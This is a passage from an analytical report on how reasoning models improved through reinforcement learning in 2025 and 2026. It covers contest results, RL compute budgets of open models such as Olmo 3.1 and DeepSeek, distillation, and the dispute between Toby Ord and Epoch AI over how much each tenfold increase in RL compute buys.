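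According to OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, as many as the best human team, and the experimental model solved the last. VentureBeat overstated GPT-5's result by crediting the model with all 12.

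OpenAI said it had not trained any of the models specifically for the contest. The models could run and test their code but had no internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an official ICPC judge marked the submissions in parallel with the human ones. But OpenAI was not an official contestant, and it didn't disclose how many solutions the models wrote or how much computing power they used.

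Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems in a combined 677 minutes. That would have placed it second, ahead of the University of Tokyo, which took 1,116 minutes to solve the same number. Gemini also solved a problem that no human team did, which was to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts as quickly as possible. Several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran tests, and then revised their work based on all the attempts. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. The public could use only a lightweight version of the model.

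By the standard of the ICPC, an AI was number one in 2025. But the ICPC is a contest between student teams, and Altman was talking about a ranking of individuals on an internal benchmark. OpenAI's launch posts for GPT-5 include no Codeforces rating to compare with o3's 2724. Google claimed only that Deep Think was level with the world's top 20 competitive programmers, based on internal tests on the 2023 and 2024 finals.

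Altman's forecast was correct, with qualifications. Within the year, an OpenAI system beat every human team at one of the most prestigious programming contests, but it lost at another, and nobody showed that it led an individual ranking. Altman had also said "maybe", so a clear miss would not have counted heavily against him.

Kevin Weil's prediction that AI would surpass human coders "forever" fares worse. If he meant competitive programming, the ICPC result supports the claim that AI would surpass humans and the AtCoder result counts against it, but testing "forever" would take many more contests. If he meant that AI would automate coding by the end of the year, he was wrong. GPT-5 failed a quarter of the SWE-bench problems that OpenAI ran, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest time horizon in METR's January table, had only an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person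 a little over five hours.

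## Open reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1, 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models publish the weights (the trained parameters), and some also publish how much compute the RL stage used and how scores changed. Readers can use these figures to estimate the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, which they could not do for the closed models released in late 2025.

Three technical reports are especially useful. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in June 2025, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the one DeepSeek released that December. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a smaller model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that also publishes its training data and code.

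| Model | RL compute | Share of pretraining | Score before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.8% | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% |
| MiniMax-M1 | about 260,000 GPU-hours | at most about 15% (rough estimate) | AIME 2024: 68% to 80% |
| Olmo 3 Think | about 55,000 GPU-hours (estimate) | about 5% | AIME 2025: 70.7% to 72.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 113,000 GPU-hours more | 11% more | AIME 2025: 72.5% to 78.1% |
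| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 266,000 GPU-hours | over 10% | rose with the RL budget, according to DeepSeek |

MiniMax ran RL on 512 H800 chips for three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700. The table's figure for RL compute as a share of pretraining is an estimate. Before RL, MiniMax continued pretraining an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, adjusted for M1's larger number of active parameters, the 7.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours. RL used about 15% as many GPU-hours, and including the original pretraining would lower that share further.

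DeepSeek says only that V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Elsewhere, it gives the same figure for the RL budget. Post-training includes more than RL, so the RL share could be slightly lower. Ten per cent of V3's pretraining is about 266,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000. The original V3, released in December 2024, used 5,000 GPU-hours for all of its post-training, or 0.2% of pretraining.

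Most of these before-and-after scores can't be used to calculate the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, because the starting model had no RL and no number of tenfold increases leads from zero to 260,000 hours. M1's answers also grew during training, to more than 20,000 tokens on average, so inference compute rose along with RL compute. A proper estimate needs two scores from the same run, both taken after some RL, which the two versions of Olmo provide.

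### The longer run behind Olmo 3.1

The Olmo team released Olmo 3 Think after 750 steps (rounds) of RL. It then let the same run continue for another 21 days on 224 H100 chips and released the result, after 2,300 steps, as Olmo 3.1 Think. Both versions have 32 billion parameters and the same pretraining. If each step cost about the same, RL compute tripled, which is 0.49 of a tenfold increase. For AIME 2025, that gives

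(78.1 − 72.5) / log₁₀(2,300 / 750) = 5.6 / 0.49 ≈ 11.5 points per tenfold.

| Test | Before RL | 750 steps | 2,300 steps | Gain per tenfold after step 750 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 11.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 7.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 8.4 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 42 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | −0.4 |
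| GPQA | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | −2.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | −10.5 |

The gains in mathematics and logic are real. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated the tests, scores had a standard deviation of about half a point on AIME 2024 and ZebraLogic. On GPQA it was 1.5 points, so the fall there may be chance. The fall on AlpacaEval is too large to be chance. DeepSeek had seen a similar fall in R1's ArenaHard score while training the model mainly on checkable problems.

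In this one run, the effect of a tenfold increase ranges across benchmarks from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 42, so it is hard to summarize in a single figure. IFBench gained most, probably because the training data included many instructions with constraints that a program can check, which is very close to what the test measures. That rate can't continue, because another tenfold increase would take the score to 110%.

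The scores also don't fit a simple log-linear curve, on which each extra step adds less than the one before. The AIME 2025 score rose by 0.24 points per hundred steps up to step 750 and by 0.36 afterwards, and gains on ZebraLogic also sped up slightly. The lower part of an S-shaped curve would show the same acceleration, but two intervals are too few to fit one. The team stopped because it ran out of compute, and reported that performance had "not yet fully saturated".

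The longer run went through the same set of problems again, so repeating problems was still useful at this scale. The comparison doesn't control for answer length. The team capped answers at 32,768 tokens for both versions, but Olmo 3.1 may have written longer answers within that limit.

The 113,000 extra GPU-hours would cost about $226,000 at $2 an hour. At the same number of GPU-hours per step, going from 2,300 steps to 23,000 would take another 1.5 million GPU-hours and cost $3 million. That is more than the $2.75 million the team gives for all of Olmo 3 Think, including pretraining. The AIME score is already 78%, so it could rise by at most 22 points.

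### Training on another model's reasoning

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). For reasoning models, the developer usually collects the teacher's worked solutions, discards the wrong ones where it can check them, and trains the student to imitate the rest. This costs far less than having the student find its own methods through RL. Spending on the student's RL therefore excludes most of the cost of making it good at reasoning.

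Scores can be a misleading guide to how much compute a model's reinforcement learning (RL) used. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning both have impressive scores, but their RL stages differed greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that Llama-Nemotron Ultra's took about 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of its pretraining compute, and Phi-4-reasoning's took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.01%. Nvidia therefore used about 2,500 times as much RL compute as Microsoft.

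The score gap between Nvidia's model and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a poor measure of how much RL helps, because both models learned from other reasoning models before any RL of their own. Nvidia used data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini, so Phi-4-reasoning got much of the benefit of o3-mini's RL without Microsoft having to repeat it. If Nvidia's model led by 10 points on some test (an invented figure), dividing by 3.4 would give about 3 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, and a forecaster might wrongly conclude that RL hardly matters. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how much of the teacher's ability the student absorbed, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute behind o3-mini. The two models also differ greatly in size: Nvidia's has 253 billion parameters and Microsoft's has 14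 billion.

Olmo 3 gives a better idea of how much imitation can do, because the team tested the model after each stage. Before RL, it trained the model on about 2.25 million examples, with reasoning mostly from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. After this stage alone, the model scored 73.5% on AIME 2024. The team tried four settings, and each trial took 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. R1-Zero had needed 101,000 hours of RL to reach 77.9%. (The comparison flatters imitation somewhat, because Olmo's base model had already seen some reasoning examples late in pretraining.)

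This also limits what we can infer about other models from Olmo 3.1's slope. The slope measures how much more RL improves a model that has already learned from two strong teachers, and a model without that earlier training might gain more or less.

By 2026, distillation had also made it harder to determine DeepSeek's own RL budget. For V3.2, DeepSeek used RL to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. It trained a general model on their output, then gave that model thousands more RL steps across all fields. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company replaced that final RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which the student model learns from its own attempts.

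The method works as follows. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist teachers, each with RL in its own field. The student then attempts a problem. At each token, the training program compares the probabilities that the student gives to every possible next token with those of the teachers, and moves the student towards them. The program minimises

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and wᵢ is the weight given to each teacher.

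V4's RL compute could then be counted as zero, since the final model has no general RL stage, or as the total across all the teachers. Neither figure is comparable with R1-Zero's 101,000 hours, so a table like the one above is already hard to extend to 2026, even for a company as forthcoming as DeepSeek.

### Whether open RL budgets grew tenfold every few months

The disclosed budgets for open models grew much more slowly than the tenfold increase every three to five months that Josh You's forecast assumed for frontier developers.

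DeepSeek offers the best comparison because V3.2 is a descendant of the model that R1 was built on. RL for R1 cost $294,000 in total, or 147,000 GPU-hours, which is 5.5% of V3's pretraining. A tenfold increase every five months, the slowest rate in the forecast, would have brought RL level with pretraining by about August 2025. Even one tenfold increase by December would have brought it to 55%. DeepSeek reported "over 10%" for V3.2, which is only a lower bound, but it is unlikely to have described 55% that way. The RL budget probably grew between two- and fivefold in eleven months.

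MiniMax's budget in June was 1.8 times R1's. Olmo's total was about 168,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than R1's, although Olmo is a far smaller model and its developer is a non-profit.

None of this refutes the forecast, which was about companies like OpenAI. The earlier estimate for Grok 4 puts xAI's spending on RL in the summer of 2025 at roughly $245 million, several hundred times DeepSeek's minimum for V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists too little post-training compute as one of three main weaknesses of open models. A shortage of chips was presumably at least part of the reason.

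DeepSeek did not run short of suitable problems, which Josh You had feared might happen to developers. It built tens of thousands of tasks from real software bugs and their fixes. It also used a model to generate 1,827 small environments, such as one for planning a trip within a budget, with tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. From these environments, it kept only the tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts.

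Scores rose quickly all the same.

| Test | R1, January 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 | V4-Pro at maximum effort, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 81.0% | 82.4% | 90.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 8.6% | 17.7% | 25.1% | 37.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 57.6% | 73.1% | 80.6% |

(The first three scores on Humanity's Last Exam cover only the questions without images, and the software used to run SWE-bench differed between models.)

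V3.2 scored 16.5 points higher than R1 on Humanity's Last Exam. If a doubling of RL compute had caused the whole gain, that would imply 55 points per tenfold increase in compute. A fivefold increase would still imply 24 points per tenfold, at least twice what Olmo 3.1 gained in mathematics and logic. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from changes other than RL compute. DeepSeek also allowed longer answers, used better training tasks and pretrained V3.2's base on almost a trillion more tokens.

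DeepSeek changed even more at once with V4. It pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters, using about three times the compute it had used for V3. Before any post-training, the new base model scored 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.5% for the V3.2 base model. DeepSeek's fast yearly progress since R1 is therefore very weak evidence of the return on RL.

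### How far open models were behind

The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted in 2024 that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks" within a year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this prediction as correct because R1 beat o1 on AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified.

The grade is right, but the reason given for it is weak, because R1 was only about level with o1 overall. R1-0528, the update DeepSeek released in May 2025, is better evidence. It scored 91.4% on AIME 2024, 12 points more than o1, and 81.0% on GPQA Diamond, 5 points more. The prediction therefore came true months before its deadline, unless "open source" requires published training data. Olmo 3.1 meets that stricter standard, but it was released after the deadline and scored far below o1 on GPQA.

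Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged closed ones by about three months up to October 2025 and have lagged by about four months since January 2026. DeepSeek's own comparisons are broadly consistent with this. In December 2025, V3.2 roughly matched the four-month-old GPT-5, though V3.2 was slightly behind on most tests. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4 trails the frontier by 3 to 6 months in reasoning.

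The trend is less clear. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argued that the gap appeared to be widening, particularly on complex tasks, and the increase from three months to four suggests the same. But one month is a small difference for a measure that jumps whenever somebody releases a model. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took first place on a leaderboard for web development. The State of AI Report counted this as fulfilling another of its predictions, that a Chinese lab would lead a major leaderboard, but noted that the lead was on only one kind of task.

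The open models also used more inference compute to reach their scores, and would have been further behind at equal output length. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, came within 0.1 points of GPT-5 on AIME 2025, but it averaged 24,000 tokens per problem, compared with 13,000 for GPT-5. V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek allowed to reason at greater length, reached a Codeforces rating of 2701 with 77,000 tokens per problem, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 2708 with 22,000.

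In January 2025, Amodei predicted that companies with small RL budgets would soon be unable to keep up. That forecast has not held up well. Eleven months later, DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-5 with an RL budget that was probably between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Amodei seems to have underestimated how cheaply others could follow a few months behind, partly by training on the reasoning of models that someone else had paid to develop.

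## The dispute over what each tenfold increase buys, October 2025 to 2026

With Olmo 3.1, outsiders had a measured gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, but only for one fairly small open model. In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to work out the same figure for OpenAI's models from the charts OpenAI published with o1 and o3. He concluded that RL scales badly and that developers had made worthwhile gains from it only because they started from such a low level. He thought another tenfold increase might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

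Epoch AI published a reply in February 2026 that accepted part of his argument and disputed his numbers. Several research groups have also measured the returns to RL in experiments with known amounts of compute, though on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's.

### The slopes of the o1 and o3 charts

The compute axes on OpenAI's two o1 charts have no numbers, but Ord judged that each covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase. Accuracy on AIME rises from about 33% to 66% on the RL chart and from about 20% to 80% on the inference chart. A chart from the o3 launch uses a different set of AIME problems and covers a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Accuracy on that chart rises from about 26% for the least-trained version of o1 to 88% for o3.

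Dividing each rise by the number of tenfold increases gives points per tenfold. But a point is easier to gain in the middle of the scale than near the ends, and the three charts cover different parts of it. Log-odds largely remove this problem. For an accuracy p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 99% has 4.6, so the scale has no maximum.

| Chart | Accuracy on AIME | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
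| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1, RL | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | 0.69 |
| o1, inference | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 1.39 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | 0.76 |

On the o1 charts, a tenfold increase in inference compute raised the score 1.8 times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute when measured in percentage points, and twice as much in log-odds. The ratio is about two to one on both scales, so it is not an artefact of using percentages. Ord's rule of thumb follows from this ratio. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference to produce the same gain, so increasing RL compute 10 times has the same effect as increasing inference compute about 3 times (the square root of ten), and increasing RL compute 10,000 times has the same effect as increasing inference compute 100 times.

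These round numbers have a large margin of error. Going from 20% to 80% would take between 4,300 and 11,000 times as much RL compute, depending on the chart and scale used. If Ord misread the o1 chart by three points at each end, the range widens to between about 1,200 and 100,000. He may also have misjudged the width of the unlabelled axes.

The longer Olmo run offers an independent check. Its log-odds gain per tenfold increase was 0.62 on AIME 2025 and 0.47 on AIME 2024. Both are a little below OpenAI's, which is decent support for Ord's reading of the charts. In the same run, however, the gain was about 1.8 on IFBench and negative on GPQA, so even an exact slope for AIME would be a poor guide to the return on RL in other kinds of work.

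Returns to inference compute vary too. Ord found a similar climb from 20% to 80% for Anthropic's first reasoning model on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, but he noted that some combinations of model and test level off sooner. When ARC Prize tested o3 with 170 times as many tokens in December 2024, the gain was only 0.36 in log-odds per tenfold increase, about half the rate for RL on AIME. The extra tokens went to more attempts at each puzzle rather than longer reasoning within each attempt. The two-to-one ratio is best read as a claim about longer reasoning on tests like AIME.

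### Checking the rule against token counts

Ord checked his rule against OpenAI's charts of performance by number of tokens written. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, so by his rule o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match it, and this agrees with OpenAI's chart. The check could have failed, so it is some evidence for the rule, although a better pretrained model could also have reduced the number of tokens o3 needed.

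His check on GPT-5 is circular. o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. But OpenAI never disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, and Ord inferred the tenfold increase from the token comparison itself. If o3 had needed twice as many tokens, the rule would have implied a fourfold increase in RL, and if it had needed five times as many, a 25-fold increase. Nobody could have shown that either was wrong. (OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 used 50 to 80% fewer tokens than o3 covers this whole range.)

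Developers can also reduce token counts without a large increase in RL. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training a reasoning model with a penalty on thinking time. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to score higher. A comparison with another model at equal scores would give a different token ratio at each stage.

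### From AIME to a million times the compute

Ord then estimated how much RL it would take to match a whole GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each of those steps took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. To convert pretraining into inference, he borrowed an exchange rate from Jones (2021) and Epoch AI, who both estimated that 100 times as much training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much inference compute. With his own rule added, the chain is

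100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × RL.

A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, and RL needs twice as many, which makes six.

The rate borrowed from Jones's paper is the weakest part of the argument. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) describes that paper as a study of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, in two-player games. Results from such games may not apply to how language models trade training compute against inference compute.

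Small errors in either rate also have a very large effect, because the rates multiply in the exponent:

RL increase = 100^(a × b),

where a is the number of tenfold increases in inference that match one in pretraining (1.5 in the borrowed estimate), and b is the number in RL that match one in inference (2 in Ord's). If b were 1.5, the answer would fall from 1,000,000 to about 32,000. If a were also 1, it would fall to 1,000. Ord himself put it at 100,000 in a later reply to a commenter. The evidence supports saying that RL alone is an expensive way to get a GPT-sized jump, but it can't tell a thousandfold increase from a millionfold one.

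### The cost of RL after parity

Ord's argument about cost depends much less on these estimates. Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit and RL starts at 0.01.

| RL cost | Total training cost | Increase in total from the last tenfold | Deployment spending at which that tenfold breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | 0.4 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | 4.2 |
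| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times | 42 |

The last column compares RL with letting the model write more tokens. By Ord's rule, writing about 3.16 times as many tokens gives the same benefit as ten times the RL, and adds 2.16 times the original cost of running the model. Increasing RL from 1 to 10 adds 9 units to the cost of training, so it is cheaper if the lifetime cost of running the model, without the extra tokens, is more than 9 / 2.16, or about 4.2 units.

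Ord noted that the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. Deployment spending on a very popular model might well pass the threshold of 4.2 times its pretraining cost. By his figures, the first tenfold increase after parity (the point where RL costs as much as pretraining) is expensive but could pay for itself. The next would need deployment spending of 42 times the pretraining cost, which is much harder to imagine. The developer also has to pay for the RL before the model has any customers.

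In October 2025 he thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached parity and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off. He estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. If his conversion is right, that increase had delivered roughly one GPT-sized jump.

A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by a million. Ord calculated that xAI, which has a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, would have to replace every GPU with five data centres as large as the existing one and use five years of the world's electricity production. Nobody could do this, even if his estimate were wrong by a fairly large amount. Even a thousandfold increase after parity would multiply training costs by about 500.

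### Ord's answers to commenters

One commenter objected that RL and inference compute are not interchangeable, because RL may raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. If 10,000 times the RL is worth only 100 times the inference, xAI should have been able to get the same performance from Grok 4 before its RL stage by letting it think 100 times longer, which seems unlikely.

In reply, Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, and said he thought most of its benefit came this way. In an example from the first reasoning models, RL had let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. He argued that the developer then pays for the longer answers every time somebody uses the model, on top of paying for the RL. This makes his position less radical than his essay suggests. He also granted that the essay's closing claim, that developers may have lost the ability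 to turn more compute into more intelligence, sounded stronger than he had intended. He did expect progress to slow, but his main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to progress.

Later experiments have tested part of the objection by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. Cheng and colleagues did this with models of 12 and 14 billion parameters. After RL on mathematics, the models most often scored higher than before with one attempt but lower with 1,024. On BoxNet, a task that the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved before RL, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. RL can therefore raise or lower a model's score over many attempts, and it seems to help most on tasks where the original model nearly always failed.

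This way of counting makes the model before RL look more useful than it is, because a user without a program to check the answers can't pick the one correct attempt out of 1,024. The tests also limited the length of each attempt, so they provide little evidence about much longer reasoning.

Another commenter questioned Ord's explanation for the poor returns. Ord had linked them to how little a model learns from a single reward at the end of a long answer. He estimated that this provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. The commenter pointed out that a fixed disadvantage would move the line on a chart to the right without making it less steep. Ord accepted this and suggested a better explanation. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training rounds. If answer length grows in proportion to the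 number of rounds, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many rounds. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of rounds, this alone halves the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

By that account, a developer could improve the return by controlling the length of answers. The commenter guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining for the same gain, whereas Ord's estimates imply three times as many. If the commenter is right, a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL.

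Ord also doubted that customers would pay for the longer answers. Many people pay about $20 a month for a chatbot, or less than $1 a day. A thousand times as much inference would cost them up to $1,000 a day, and he thought most people would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future. That would allow one tenfold increase, after which answers could get longer only as fast as computing got cheaper. He was sceptical that companies would pay far more for work such as programming, but he allowed that they might.

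### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL. It also agrees that RL lets models solve harder tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. It disagrees with him about how long the extra cost lasts and how much anyone can learn from the o1 charts.

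Epoch estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch's range.

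Smaller models trained on the reasoning of larger ones contribute to this fall, as do more concise reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. Epoch thinks the fall may slow, because very small models may never become good at general work. It also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since models trained on another model's reasoning tend to do better on tests than in practice.

Ord had assumed that prices would fall more slowly, by about threefold a year. If a GPT-sized jump did require 1,000 times as much inference compute, the price per answer would take six years to return to its old level at his rate, and between three and a little over four years at Epoch's. The newest capabilities would still be expensive for years under either estimate, so Epoch's argument is strongest for people who are content to use last year's best model.

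Epoch also objects that better algorithms can make the slope much steeper. It points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which their recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used. If OpenAI had doubled its own slope since o1, a tenfold increase in RL would help as much as a tenfold increase in inference. Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100, and his figure of one million would fall to 1,000.

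Epoch AI can't show that OpenAI did this. It argues that the company had little reason to economise on RL compute while RL was a tiny share of its costs, and has probably found better methods and training tasks since. That is plausible, but Epoch AI concedes that the experiments it cites used far less compute than o1 or o3.

### What ScaleRL measured

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for these experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They called their best recipe ScaleRL. They measured progress by the share of correct attempts on the held-out problems, and described each run with their S-shaped curve, which has a starting score R₀, a ceiling A, a midpoint C_mid and a steepness B.

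The researchers mainly tested whether the first part of a training run could predict the rest. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours also successfully predicted scores up to 45,000. These predictions covered a doubling and a near-tripling of compute, well short of a tenfold increase. The longest run used less than a thousandth of the chip-hours estimated earlier for Grok 4's RL stage.

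Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling substantially. Using more precise (32-bit) arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. The added precision reduces a mismatch between the program that writes the answers and the program that adjusts the model, which compute slightly different probabilities. Replacing DAPO, a common training objective, with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling, as did dropping problems once the model got them right at least 90% of the time.

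Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. When Khatri and colleagues increased the maximum answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model did worse at first and overtook the shorter run later, so a developer who compared the two early would have chosen the wrong one. Model size also mattered a great deal. The larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute.

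Other changes mainly affected speed. Producing answers and training on them more continuously left fewer chips idle, and the model approached nearly the same ceiling sooner. How the recipe averaged and normalised rewards made little difference to the ceiling.

The distinction is not entirely clean. When the researchers took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached almost the same ceiling. Repeated runs of the same recipe suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points. Several of the improvements evidently solve overlapping problems, so their separate gains can't simply be added together. Still, the experiments support Epoch's general point that the return on RL compute depends on the method, so one developer's charts from 2024 can't establish a rate that holds for every method.

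### Why developers' charts are so straight

The S-curve can be rearranged as

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B.

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still available. If R₀ were 0 and A were 100%, this ratio would be the ordinary odds of a correct answer, and o1's slope of 0.69 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute would correspond to a B of 0.3. In the 16,000-hour ScaleRL runs, B was about 2. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes a ninefold increase in compute when B is 2, and a more than two-millionfold increase when B is 0.3.

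OpenAI's line is therefore much flatter than a ScaleRL run and continues much further. Part of the difference may come from the tests and the models. But a likely reason is that OpenAI kept changing its recipe as it added compute, for example by supplying harder problems or allowing longer answers. Each change could start a new curve before the previous one had flattened, and together the curves could look like a straight line.

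Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear improvement over thousands of RL steps for a model with 35 billion active parameters. During the longest run, which covered science, mathematics and contest programming, Microsoft raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in five stages. It also switched to a better pretrained model when one became available, and trained the new model on answers from the old run to preserve earlier progress. From a collection of more than 5 million problems, it selected those that the current model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. The slope of such a run therefore measures the progress of a whole development programme, including some extra inference compute.

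If OpenAI's charts have a similar history, Ord's slope already includes some of the improvement in methods that Epoch expected to add to it. This would weaken Epoch's objection, because the slope would be low even with that improvement included. It would also mean that the charts don't isolate the effect of RL compute, as Ord's rule needs them to.

Meta likewise reports that Muse Spark's accuracy on its training problems grew log-linearly, both with one attempt per problem and with 16. It says accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not seen in training. Meta measured compute in RL steps, but a step uses more compute when answers are longer, so the gain per step is not the same as the gain per unit of compute.

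A straight line that fits the start of a run may also fail later. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line. The other run, which added 5,000 programming problems to the same set, flattened on several tests, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. This fairly small change in the training problems reversed which curve predicted better. Predictions were also more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning.

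The choice of score also affects whether gains from compute can be predicted, even outside language models. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small game-playing agents with RL. They could not reliably extrapolate the average game score, but they could extrapolate an Elo rating computed by comparing agents' results on the same game levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, so on the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another does better on roughly four levels out of five. The prediction still worked at 100 times the compute. Like log-odds, Elo has no maximum. But Zheng and colleagues argued against expecting such a scaling law in every RL environment, because in one of their two games the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

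### Better pretraining makes RL worth more

In his comparison, Ord treats the gains from scaling RL and pretraining as fixed and independent of each other. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gain from RL depends on the model it starts from.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran RL on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from the same compute and data. Performance followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in resources multiplies the measured quantity by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points. The advantage of size tended to level off among the largest models. When problems were scarce, the total amount of training mattered more than how many of the problems were new, which fits Olmo's improvement during a second pass through the same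 set.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The researchers used chess because the same experiment would cost far too much with frontier models. They pretrained small models on records of human games, trained them on examples of written-out analysis, and then ran RL on chess puzzles, rewarding the models only when every move in the solution was correct.

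Within the tested range, each tenfold increase in RL compute added roughly the same number of points for a given pretrained model. Models that had seen more pretraining data scored higher at any given amount of RL and gained more points from each tenfold increase. A smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics showed the same pattern across 14 stages of pretraining. So if developers improve pretraining while they scale RL, a slope measured on o1 will underestimate what later models gain from each tenfold increase.

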